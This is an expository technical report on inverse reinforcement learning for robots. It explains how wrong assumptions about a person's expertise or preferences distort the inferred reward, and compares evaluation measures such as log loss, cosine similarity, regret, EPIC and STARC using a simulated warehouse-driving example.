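# How wrong assumptions about people distort the objectives robots infer: evidence from simulation

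## What does the robot infer, and what must it assume about the person?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a numerical score, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced this problem to machine learning in 2000. Roboticists took it up because a good reward function is hard to write by hand. For example, plenty of people can show a robot how to scramble an egg, but nobody has a ready reward function for it. Economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the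 two fields developed much the same mathematics. The largest real application that they know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

A robot cannot determine a person's objective from behaviour alone. A person who takes the long way round a storage area may dislike driving through it, or may have steered badly. To tell these apart, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's objective turns into actions. If that assumption is wrong, it introduces an error into the inferred objective, and the error can be large. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020), one measure of error was about a hundred times larger when the robot assumed the wrong level of skill in a simulated person than when it estimated skill and objective together.

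### A robot in a warehouse

In their test case, which serves as a running example here, a person steers a mobile robot by remote control across a warehouse floor to a fixed destination. The map marks preferred roads with a direction of travel, zones to avoid, slow-down zones and areas with heavy traffic. The person has some view of how much each rule matters and how much time a short cut must save to justify breaking one, and the robot has to infer this from the driving. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2019), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, worked on a similar problem with a map adapted from a real industrial facility, on which users drew the roads and zones themselves.

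Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which in the warehouse is mainly the robot's position on a grid. An action is one of the available moves, which here are up, down, left and right. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another (in this simulated warehouse every move succeeds), and a discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how somebody drives.

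The objective enters through features, numbers that describe each step of the journey. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use five: path length, and whether the robot is on a road, in a zone to avoid, in a slow-down zone or in a busy area. The reward for a step is a weighted sum of them,

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ₅φ₅,

where the φs are the features, which the robot knows, and the θs are the preference weights, which it does not. The true weights are θ* and the robot's estimate is θ̂. Adding up the rewards that a person can expect after taking action a in state s, and acting well from then on, gives the action value Q(s,a).

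A simple example with invented numbers shows how weights affect choices. The destination lies behind a zone to avoid. The direct route takes 20 steps, four of them inside the zone, and the road around it takes 26. Each step subtracts 1 point from a route's score, and each step inside the zone subtracts another w points. For a careful person with w = 2, the direct route scores −28 and the road −26, so the road is better by 2 points. For a hurried person with w = 1, the direct route scores −24 and is better by 2 points.

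### Why the model of the person has to allow for mistakes

If people never erred, one trip would be enough to tell these two apart. Wilde and colleagues made this assumption when they showed users pairs of paths and, after each answer, discarded all weights under which the chosen path would have been worse. The method learns quickly, but one careless answer permanently removes the true weights. *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) uses probabilities instead, to allow for users who sometimes answer against their own preferences.

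The usual way to allow for mistakes is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person in that state. In short, P(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices favour better actions. With β = 0 the careful person above picks a route at random. With β = 0.25 they take the road 62% of the time, with β = 1 it is 88%, and with β = 5 they practically never drive through the zone. Only differences between action values matter, and a costly mistake is always less likely than a cheap one. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, already called this rule the de facto standard for describing imperfect demonstrators.

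Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, following earlier work on educational games, define expertise as "the capability of making action choices that best align with an agent's ...". Expertise therefore depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants to drive a long loop because they prefer roads is an expert if they never stray from it, but not if they keep entering the avoid zone by mistake, even if they arrive sooner.

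The formula allows more than one interpretation of the randomness. As Rawat and Rust explain, early Bayesian work in machine learning treated it as error around an optimal plan. Econometricians get the same formula for a person who makes no errors but responds to circumstances the observer can't see, such as a puddle on the road. A third version, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the objective. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use this version because it allows for several good ways to do the same task. The choice rule keeps its form, but the action values become "soft" values that include the expected bonus. Calling β a measure of expertise is therefore an interpretation, and it makes a person who takes detours for good reasons the observer can't see look like a poor driver.

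### The Bayesian update

The robot starts with a prior, a probability for every combination of weights and expertise in its hypothesis set. It then watches a demonstration ξ, which is a sequence of states and actions, and computes how likely each combination was to produce it by multiplying the choice probabilities along the way. Bayes' rule gives the new beliefs:

P(θ,β|ξ) ∝ P(ξ|θ,β) · P(θ,β), with P(ξ|θ,β) = ∏ P(aₜ|sₜ; θ,β).

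In the small example, suppose the robot considers four kinds of driver: careful or hurried, each with β = 1 or β = 0.25, all equally likely at first. The person then drives straight through the zone. A hurried driver has an 88% chance of doing this if β = 1 and 62% if β = 0.25, while a careful driver has a 12% chance if β = 1 and 38% if β = 0.25. Rescaling these chances to add up to one gives a 75% probability that the person is hurried. That probability would have been 88% if the robot had been certain from the start that β = 1, and 62% if it had been certain that β = 0.25. How strongly the same drive suggests that the person is hurried therefore depends on how reliable the robot assumes the person to be.

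The first trip provides no evidence about expertise, since the two values of β are still equally likely after it. The person then makes the trip again and takes the road. The preferences are equally likely again, but the probability of the lower β has risen to 69%, because noisier drivers are more likely to make inconsistent choices. A robot can therefore use the same data to infer the weights from which way the choices lean and expertise from how much they scatter.

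### Expertise and the size of the weights

That 69% depends on the example's assumption that a step costs 1 point. Suppose the robot had also considered people with β = 1 for whom all costs are a quarter as large. Their routes would differ by half a point instead of two, and they would choose each route exactly as often as people with β = 0.25 and the original costs. The robot could not tell from these choices whether a person is noisy with strong preferences or reliable with weak ones.

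The general statement is easier to see with the temperature τ = 1/β, which measures noise, so that low values mean high expertise. The choice rule becomes P(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/τ). Multiply the reward by some positive constant c. Action values are sums of rewards, so they grow by the same factor, and if τ grows by c as well, then

cQ(s,a) / (cτ) = Q(s,a) / τ,

and the policy stays as it was. The soft version needs one more step, because there the value of a state, V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), itself contains the temperature. Replacing Q by cQ and τ by cτ turns V into cV, so the scaled values solve the scaled equations and the quotient again comes out the same.

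Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change what a perfect optimiser does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares it to counting in cents instead of dollars. But for a noisy-rational person with a fixed β, it does change the predicted behaviour. Šošić and colleagues point out that if the robot merely assumes a larger reward at the goal, it will treat the demonstrator as more capable, although the task is no easier and the best route is the same. β then has to be readjusted, and the model provides no reference level for doing so.

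The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals the difference of their Q-values divided by τ. The data determine only this quotient, and more driving in the same warehouse cannot separate the Q-value difference from τ. For the noisy-rational model with a known β = 1/τ, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the full policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One, potential shaping, assigns a score to each state and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward at every step. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while leaving its expected reward the same. Neither allows the reward to be rescaled freely, so knowing β is enough to recover the reward's size. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result, again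 for a given β. The robot could also recover β from the reward's size, but it must be given one of the two.

In practice researchers fix the size of the weights. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues restrict the candidate weights in their main experiments to vectors whose entries add up to 1. Wilde and colleagues measure weights in units of travel time, so the weight on a rule is the time saving for which the user would accept breaking it. Their method has no temperature, but in a noisy-rational version τ would also be a time. A person with τ = 5 seconds would pick the better of two paths that differ by 5 seconds about 73% of the time. Setting only an upper limit on the weights is a weaker fix, because weights and temperature can still shrink together, and which version the robot infers then depends on the prior. Fixing the size also causes a problem when the robot compares people. If everyone's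 weights must add up to 1, the robot will mistake someone who doesn't care much about any of the warehouse rules for a novice.

The notation is confusing because papers use β for different quantities. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use it for the temperature, which is 0.01 for their most expert simulated people and 10 for the least. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use it for the inverse of temperature, so a perfect chooser has an infinite β. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) multiplies Q by β but still calls β a temperature. In Rawat and Rust, the temperature is σ and β is the discount factor. In this report, β is always the rationality coefficient and τ is its inverse, whatever letters the original papers use.

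### What the robot can get wrong

The update is only as good as what goes into it. Misspecification, a mismatch between the robot's assumptions and the person who produced the data, can enter in at least five places:

- The robot may take the person's preferences as known, for instance by giving every driver the same weights, and be wrong about them.
- It may assume the wrong expertise, most often by treating every demonstrator as an expert.
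- It may assume the wrong type of bias, and model a person who consistently thinks only a few steps ahead as one who errs at random.
- It may be wrong about the available options, the choice set, and read meaning into a detour when the driver had no other route.
- It may lack a feature that the person cares about, such as keeping clear of a noisy machine that is not on the map.

The first two are errors in the values of θ and β, which a robot can reduce by estimating both. The others concern the form of the model, so better estimates of θ and β don't remove them.

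### Why researchers simulate people

Chan and colleagues explain that the damage done by a wrong assumption is hard to measure with real people, because nobody knows their true objectives. Asking participants to state their objectives, then checking whether an algorithm recovers them from behaviour, doesn't solve this, because statements are behaviour too. Turning them into a reward function takes another assumption about how people report what they want, and if that assumption is wrong, the experimenter has no way to notice. Experimenters also can't assign someone a single bias of a chosen strength, because people already have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists have probably not yet described.

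Carreno-Medrano and colleagues ran into the first problem when they applied their method to recorded drives by six real users. They had no true weights to compare the estimates with, so they checked whether the estimates were consistent with path lengths and broken rules, and whether an expert with the inferred weights would drive a similar but cleaner route. These checks are sensible, but they don't settle every case. One user drove about as well as the better drivers but received a low expertise estimate, because the drive could have come from either a skilled driver who gave no weight to using roads or a clumsy one who gave no weight to avoiding restricted areas.

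With a simulated human, the experimenter can check the robot's inference against the truth. The experimenter picks the true weights and the true temperature (or a particular bias), computes the policy that follows from them, and simulates drives by sampling actions from that policy. The inference algorithm receives only the drives. The experimenter can then compare its estimate with the true values, and can rerun the algorithm on the same drives with one assumption changed, which keeps every other source of error constant. However, a simulated driver makes only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to program.

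## How is an inferred objective scored when the true one is known?

In most simulation studies of wrong assumptions, the experimenter runs the inference on the same simulated drives under several human models, one of them correct. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe an idealised version in which a function g produces the person's policy from the true reward R\*, but the robot believes that a function f did. The robot therefore infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R\*). If f and g are the same, any error in R′ comes from ambiguity in the behaviour, and any additional error when they differ comes from misspecification. Measuring the error requires a definition of distance between R′ and R\*, and the several definitions available can rank the same two estimates in opposite order.

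### Crossing true people with assumed models

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues ran 300 such tests, with 20 drives for each combination of five warehouse maps and three levels of expertise. For every simulated person, they compared three robots. The first considered every combination of weights and temperature in its hypothesis set, including the true one. The second assumed a wrong set of weights and inferred only the temperature. The third assumed a wrong temperature, always from a different expertise group than the person's, and inferred only the weights.

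Chan and colleagues vary the type of bias as well as its strength. Their simplest test bed has 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate objectives. These problems are small enough for an exact Bayesian update, so approximation errors can't be mistaken for the effects of a wrong human model.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, start with a simulated person who fits the robot's model exactly, then increase the person's bias step by step. This gives them a curve instead of a single comparison. For recorded human play of a lunar landing game, they instead keep the human policy fixed and gradually move the robot's model towards it.

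Such a curve also needs a measure of how wrong the human model is. Hong and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D = Σ π_H(a|s) log[π_H(a|s) / π_M(a|s)],

where the sum runs over actions, π_H is the person's actual policy and π_M the policy that the robot assumes. It is zero if the two agree. It is infinite if the person ever does something that the model rules out, so a single slip is enough if the robot assumes a perfect driver. One version averages D over the states that the person visits, given their true objective. A stricter one takes the worst case over all states and all objectives.

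### Log loss, and the comparison with the prior

After the update, the robot has a probability for every candidate objective. Chan and colleagues score it by the probability that it gives to the true one:

log loss = E[−log P(θ\*|ξ)],

averaged over true objectives and over the drives they produce. Lower is better, and a robot that is certain of the truth scores zero.

The careful and hurried drivers from the earlier warehouse example show how the crossed design works with this measure. The two types are again equally likely at first. The robot sees one trip, and it is certain of β from the start, rightly or wrongly. Its average log loss (with natural logarithms) is then:

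| | Robot assumes β = 1 | Robot assumes β = 0.25 | Robot keeps its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person has β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Person has β = 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The last column shows not only that 0.88 is worse than 0.66, but that a robot which mistakes this unreliable driver for a reliable one would do better to ignore the trip altogether. Learning from behaviour can't be worse than ignoring it on average if the model and prior are correct, because the expected loss is then the prior's loss minus the information that the behaviour carries about the objective, and that information is never negative. With a wrong model it can be worse, because the robot can become confident in the wrong answer, and the penalty for that has no upper limit.

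The prior's loss also depends on the number of candidates, so raw losses from different studies are not comparable. In a driving simulation with four candidate objectives, Chan and colleagues measured a log loss of 1.383 for one kind of driver, even though the robot had the correct human model. Before seeing any data, a robot that considers all four equally likely has a loss of log 4, or 1.386. The robot had learned almost nothing, because this driver behaved in much the same way under all four objectives.

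Log loss counts that ambiguity as an error even if it would never affect a drive. It also doesn't measure how far the wrong candidates are from the truth. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.4), putting 30% probability on (0.61, 0.39) is penalized as much as putting 30% on (0.1, 0.9). And if the true weights are missing from the hypothesis set, their probability is zero and the loss is infinite. To test that case, an experimenter needs a score that measures how close an estimate is to the true weights.

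### Weights that look right and routes that are right

Most studies therefore reduce the posterior to a single estimate θ̂, often its mean, and compare that with θ\*. The simplest comparison is the squared distance,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² = Σ (θ̂ᵢ − θ\*ᵢ)²,

which Hong and colleagues use. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use cosine similarity,

cos(θ\*, θ̂) = θ\*·θ̂ / (‖θ\*‖ ‖θ̂‖),

which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. (Their printed formula subtracts the fraction from 1, but their text treats 1 as perfect agreement.) Regret, by contrast, concerns behaviour:

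regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂).

Here J is the expected total reward under the true weights, π\* is the best policy for the true weights, and π̂ is the best policy for the estimate.

Suppose a person wants to minimize a weighted sum of time and zone crossings, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Route A takes 4 units of time and crosses zones twice. Route B takes 6 units and crosses none. The sum is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 for route A and 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 for route B, so the person prefers A.

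One robot infers the weights (0.8, 0.2), which give A a cost of 3.6 and B a cost of 4.8. It chooses A, which is also the better option under the person's true weights. A second robot infers (0.45, 0.55), which give A a cost of 2.9 and B a cost of 2.7. It chooses B, which costs 0.4 more than A under the true weights, even though its estimate is closer to those weights by both distance and cosine.

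If route A instead crosses zones four times, its true cost rises to 4.0, so the person prefers B. The robot with (0.8, 0.2) still chooses A, and the robot with (0.45, 0.55) still chooses B. The regrets swap, although neither the person nor the estimates have changed.

| Estimate | Squared distance | Cosine | Regret if A has 2 crossings | Regret if A has 4 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.080 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.4 |
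| (0.45, 0.55) | 0.045 | 0.96 | 0.4 | 0 |

Hong and colleagues don't score performance in one environment, because an inferred objective, unlike a copy of what the person did, is meant to be used in places where nobody has demonstrated anything. In some environments, a small difference between the inferred and true objectives causes a large loss, so they could not derive any bound on the loss without knowing the test environment. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes the same limitation in its own version of regret, the reward collected relative to the best possible, and calls the measure "not global".

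Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a starker example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A user likes A best, then B, then C, but the robot infers the order A, C, B. The error is hidden while A is available, because the robot correctly picks A, but once A is blocked it picks C, the user's least preferred option.

Regret can also be hard to compute in a large task, because the search for the best policy under the inferred objective may fail. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that when the resulting policy performs badly, it is then unclear whether the objective or the planner was wrong. This hardly matters in a small warehouse grid, where a computer can solve the planning problem exactly.

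### What the weights leave out

Distance between weights can also mislead. Doubling all the weights changes no optimal route, but it moves (0.6, 0.4) to (1.2, 0.8), a squared distance of 0.52, which is much worse than either estimate in the table. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a tiny reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close together even though they rank all policies in opposite order. Hong and colleagues concede that reward functions may not vary smoothly with their parameters, and they suggest more robust measures for future work. The choice does less harm in their own experiments because the unknown is a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and an error in a position is easy to interpret.

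Cosine similarity doesn't change when all the weights are rescaled together, but it can change when a single feature is rescaled. If we measure time in units twice as long, route A takes 2 units instead of 4 and the weight on time doubles, so preferences between routes stay the same. But the true weights are now (1.2, 0.4) and the estimates are (1.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.55). Their cosines are 0.98 and 0.97, so the first estimate now scores higher than the second.

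High cosines are also easy to get when all weights are positive. A robot that has seen no drives and guesses (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.98 in the original units, higher than both estimates. As with log loss, we need the prior's score to interpret a cosine of 0.9.

Published results show the same disagreements. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared two versions of their method that had nearly equal average cosines, 0.88 and 0.90, but differed by a factor of about 2.5 on the behavioural measure. In the driving simulation of Chan and colleagues, the weights inferred from a driver who planned three steps ahead had a cosine of 0.999 and a normalised return of 0.939, while those inferred from a driver who planned five steps ahead had a lower cosine, 0.940, but a higher return, 0.981. Planning in that simulation was approximate, which may explain some of the reversal.

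Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2022), in *Do We Use the Right Measure?*, review the measures that human-robot interaction researchers use with simulated users. They sort most of these measures into two classes and show, with a worst-case analysis and several examples, that measures in both classes can fail to indicate how good the learned behaviour is. I therefore put little trust in a result that holds on only one kind of measure.

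### The soft-value difference

The behavioural measure of Carreno-Medrano and colleagues is not regret in the sense above, although they call it policy regret. They compute the soft value of every state twice, once with the true weights and once with the inferred ones, and average the gap:

(1/|S|) Σₛ |V(s; θ\*,τ\*) − V(s; θ̂,τ\*)| / maxₛ V(s; θ\*,τ\*),

where |S| is the number of states. Both values use the true temperature τ\*, whatever temperature the robot inferred, so only errors in the weights count directly. The division is there because the bonus for varied behaviour in soft values grows with the temperature. Without it, results for experts and novices would not be comparable.

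The soft-value difference was introduced because cosine similarity penalises an estimate whose weights differ from the true ones, even when both lead to the same behaviour. But the soft-value difference also penalises such an estimate. Unlike regret, which scores both policies by the true weights, it scores each policy by the weights that produced it, so it mixes a change in behaviour with a change in how the same behaviour scores.

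The first estimate in the route example shows this. If the driver is near-perfect, so that the bonus is negligible, and route A has two crossings, then A is the best route under both sets of weights. It costs 3.6 under the inferred weights and 3.2 under the true ones, so the values at the start differ by 0.4 even though the robot would drive as the person wants. Under the second estimate, which sends the robot the wrong way, the best route costs 2.7, so the gap is 0.5. The two value gaps are nearly equal, but the regret is 0 for the first estimate and 0.4 for the second.

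A gap of zero in one state doesn't prove good behaviour either. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, an estimate of about (0.53, 0.60) makes B the best route at a cost of 3.2, which equals the true value at the start even though B is the wrong route. Averaging the gap over all states makes such coincidences less likely to decide the result. A small difference across a whole map is fairly good evidence that behaviour would be similar, but a large difference is weaker evidence that behaviour would differ.

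The division also makes the score depend on rewards that don't affect route choices. Suppose both objectives include the same fixed reward for reaching the destination. Ignoring discounting, raising that reward leaves every route choice and every gap unchanged, but it raises the largest true value, so the score falls. Percentages on this scale therefore have no meaning outside the study that produced them. Ratios within a study are safer. The hundredfold increase that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues found for wrong expertise assumptions is such a ratio, but it doesn't mean that the robot lost a hundred times as much reward.

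### Errors in expertise

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues score estimates of expertise by the absolute difference between the true and estimated temperatures, |τ\* − τ̂|. Their hypothesis set contains two temperatures each for experts (0.01 and 0.09), people of medium skill (0.5 and 1) and novices (5 and 10).

If the robot mistakes an expert (τ = 0.01) for someone of medium skill (τ = 0.5), the error is 0.49. If it confuses the two kinds of novice, the error is 5, ten times as large. But the first mistake is surely more serious. The same researchers observed that drives at τ = 5 tend not to differ from drives at higher temperatures, so confusing the novices has few consequences.

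The ranking depends on the choice of scale. On the rationality coefficient β = 1/τ, the first error is 98 and the second is 0.1. Comparing logarithms would be fairer, since the result depends only on the factor by which the robot is wrong (50 in the first case, 2 in the second). Any average of |τ\* − τ̂| over all levels mostly reflects the novices, so reporting each level separately is more informative.

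Because the estimate is a mean, it can fall outside the robot's hypothesis set. A robot that gives equal probability to τ = 5 and τ = 10 reports 7.5, and its error is 2.5 whichever value is true.

### Distances between whole reward functions

Gleave and colleagues designed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare objectives directly, without planning, and to ignore differences that never change which policy is best. EPIC uses the reward for every possible step from a state s through an action a to a next state s′, so it also applies to objectives that are not weighted sums.

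It begins by removing potential shaping. To do so, EPIC replaces each reward R(s,a,s′) by

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the two. The other terms do the same for s′ and for constant shifts. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

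EPIC then draws many steps from a chosen coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance. Equivalent objectives have distance 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exactly opposed ones 1.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from planning with R₂ instead of the true R₁ is at most 16K‖R₁‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance between them. K is large enough that neither optimal policy, at any time, makes a step more than K times as likely as it is in the coverage distribution. The guarantee holds even for environments nobody has tested, but it can be very loose. With a uniform coverage distribution over a grid of 100 cells and four actions, K can be as high as 40,000. No matching lower limit can hold for arbitrary environments, because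 if the next state were random whatever the robot did, all objectives would have zero regret.

A uniform distribution also includes steps that can't happen, such as a jump from one corner of the warehouse to the other. Gleave and colleagues allow this on purpose, because a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a learned reward may have arbitrary values for steps unlike anything in its training data. So in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) use the transition probabilities when they remove shaping. Their experiments suggest that the resulting distance, DARD, predicts performance reliably as long as those probabilities don't change much between evaluation and use, but the paper doesn't prove a limit on regret.

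Skalse and colleagues propose a family of measures called STARC, which also ignore the other change that behaviour cannot reveal, shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. Skalse and Abate show that such a shift can produce an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. For each of the two rewards being compared, the version of STARC they use finds the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping or such shifts, then divides that reward by its length. The distance is half the length of the difference between the two results.

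A distance of 0 means that two objectives rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means the opposite order. An objective that is indifferent between all policies is 0.5 away from any that is not. (Skalse and Abate also give about 0.5 for unrelated objectives, but by their formula two perpendicular ones are 0.71 apart.)

STARC distances bound worst-case regret from above and below, up to constants. This regret is the largest loss under the true objective from switching to a policy that is at least as good under the inferred one. It covers every such switch, not just the one between the two optimal policies. Because of the two bounds, the largest loss is small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large.

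Another approach, which takes less computation, is to compare rankings of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores learned objectives with a coefficient called TAC, which measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. The paper's tasks were long and continuous, and finding optimal policies for them was intractable. The coefficient is reliable only if the set of trajectories is large and varied.

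All of these distances still depend on the environment, as regret did in the two-route example. If the environment consists only of the choice between routes A and B, the estimate (0.8, 0.2) has a STARC distance of 0 and (0.45, 0.55) has a distance of 1. With four crossings on route A, the two values swap, as the regrets did, because the same weights now produce different rewards. Each distance is either 0 or 1 here because there is only one comparison to get right. On a full warehouse map, with many starting points and detours, an estimate can rank some routes correctly and others incorrectly, which gives it a distance between 0 and 1.

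## What happens when the robot assumes the wrong preferences or the wrong expertise?

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used their 300 warehouse tests to find out what a robot loses by treating either a person's preferences or their expertise as already known. The results below come from the 2020 version of the work, and some numbers may differ in the version that Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2023) later published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*.

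The six temperatures cover a very wide range of skill. In the two-route example from the start, a careful person prefers the road around the zone. If their weights have to add up to 1, as in the study's main experiments, the road is better by two thirds of a point. The choice rule then gives these chances of taking it:

| Level | τ | Chance of taking the preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.01 | 100% |
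| Expert | 0.09 | 99.9% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 79% |
| Medium | 1 | 66% |
| Novice | 5 | 53% |
| Novice | 10 | 52% |

So the simulated novices choose routes almost at random. A real drive has many choices, some with much more at stake than this one, so even a novice's drive contains some information about what they want.

The comparison included three robots. The joint robot inferred both the weights and the temperature, the fixed-preferences robot inferred only the temperature, and the fixed-expertise robot inferred only the weights.

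### Inference over a list of candidates

The simpler of the study's two inference methods works with a finite list. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues gave the robot between 5 and 20 candidate weight vectors, which with six temperatures makes 30 to 120 combinations. For each combination, the robot has to work out how such a person would drive. It starts with a rough guess at the value V of every state and then repeats two calculations,

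Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV(s′) and V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ),

until the values stop changing. Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The choice rule then gives the probability of each move.

Solving for the values takes the most computation, but the robot only has to do it once for each combination and map. It can then look up the probability of each observed move and apply the Bayesian update from the first section. Its final estimates are averages over the list, weighted by the resulting probabilities.

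The fixed-preferences and fixed-expertise robots do the same calculation with a shorter list of combinations. Neither can assign probability to the true combination, because that combination is not on its list.

### Wrong preferences make skilled people look clumsy

The fixed-preferences robot misjudged expertise, and giving it 40 drives instead of 20 did not help. The two-route example shows why more data can't fix this. Suppose that the driver is a careful expert with τ = 0.01, who takes the road on every one of 20 trips, while the robot is certain that the driver is hurried. Under hurried weights that add up to 1, the direct route is better by one point, so the robot counts all 20 trips as mistakes. The only people on its list who would plausibly make that many mistakes are novices. If all combinations were equally likely at first, the robots end up with these beliefs about the temperature:

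| τ | Joint robot | Robot that assumes hurried weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.09 | 49% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 75% |

The joint robot's average is 0.05, and the other robot's is 8.7. After 40 trips with the same result, the other robot's average rises to 9.5, so the additional data have moved its estimate further from the truth.

Assumed weights are rarely wrong about every choice. Suppose the driver never errs, all choices have the same value difference d under the assumed weights, and those weights agree with the driver on a share p of the choices, where p is more than half. With plenty of data, a robot that can pick any temperature will settle on the one that predicts this share:

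τ̂ = d / log(p/(1 − p)).

With d = 1, agreement on 90% of choices gives an estimate of 0.46, which is medium skill on the study's scale, even though the driver made no mistakes. Agreement on 75% gives 0.91, and the estimate grows without limit as agreement falls towards 50%. The number of drives doesn't appear in the formula, so more drives only make the robot more certain of the wrong value.

By the same reasoning, wrong weights should do the most damage when the driver is an expert. Someone who drives almost at random looks that way under any weights, so a robot with the wrong weights will still recognise a novice.

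Fixing the preferences is reasonable because people often work towards a goal somebody else has set. Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Estimation of Users' Expertise Level*, estimated expertise in this way from the behaviour of real people. Their participants, recruited online, did a simulated version of kitting, the factory job of collecting parts and arranging them on a tray. They had to bring each container to an unloading platform, take out the part, place it on the tray and return the container, using as few actions as possible. Of the 35 participants, 28 finished all seven tasks.

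A planning program worked out how many actions a person would need to finish the task after each possible next move. The robot then sorted the moves into optimal ones, redundant ones and mistakes, and applied the noisy-rational rule to these three categories rather than to individual moves. This keeps the estimate from depending on how many different mistakes are possible in a situation. For example, suppose finishing takes 10 more actions after an optimal move, 11 after a redundant one and 12 after a mistake. A person with β = 5 makes the optimal move 99% of the time, and a person with β = 0.5 does so 51% of the time. The researchers considered values of β from 0.5 to 5. Because each move is independent given β and the situation, the robot can update its estimate after every move.

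The estimates correlated strongly with how well participants did. The method could also tell novices from experts after seeing, on average, a third of the novices' errors, which is early enough for a robot to offer help. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Write V\*(s) for the fewest actions needed from situation s. A move from s to s′ wastes 1 + V\*(s′) − V\*(s) actions, which is zero if the move is optimal. Adding this up over a whole task, the intermediate values cancel:

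Σ [1 + V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ)] = (actions taken) − (fewest actions possible).

Apart from normalising terms, the probability that the noisy-rational rule assigns to a session depends only on β and this total. The researchers ranked participants' performance by their total number of actions. Within a task, the expertise estimate and the performance measure are therefore largely the same quantity, so a strong correlation between them mostly confirms that the calculation works.

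Participants in the kitting study had been told what to optimise, which a warehouse robot usually can't count on. Even so, a participant who preferred finishing quickly to saving actions would have received a low estimate of expertise. Such differences in preference are normal in the warehouse, where drivers have their own views about which rules matter. A robot that mistakes a different preference for a lack of expertise will offer help to drivers who don't need it and discount demonstrations it should have learned from.

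### Where the factor of a hundred comes from

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report a soft-value difference about 100 times larger for the fixed-expertise robot than for the joint robot. This measure doesn't directly count errors in the temperature, so the whole increase comes from worse weights.

The paper's introduction claims more broadly that wrong assumptions worsen "performance metrics" by two orders of magnitude. The results support this only for the soft-value difference, and only when the robot assumes the wrong expertise. Some of the other measures couldn't show such a change. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so it would have to fall below 0.01 to be a hundred times worse, which means the estimated weights would be almost perpendicular to the true ones. If no weight is negative, the robot would have to put nearly all the weight on features the person hardly cares about.

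The paper's text also gives the ratio without the two averages behind it. A ratio of 100 could mean that the error rose from 0.5% to 50% of the largest value on the map, or from 0.001% to 0.1%, a change nobody would notice in how the robot drives.

I would expect the ratio to be large in this design almost regardless of how harmful the wrong assumption is.

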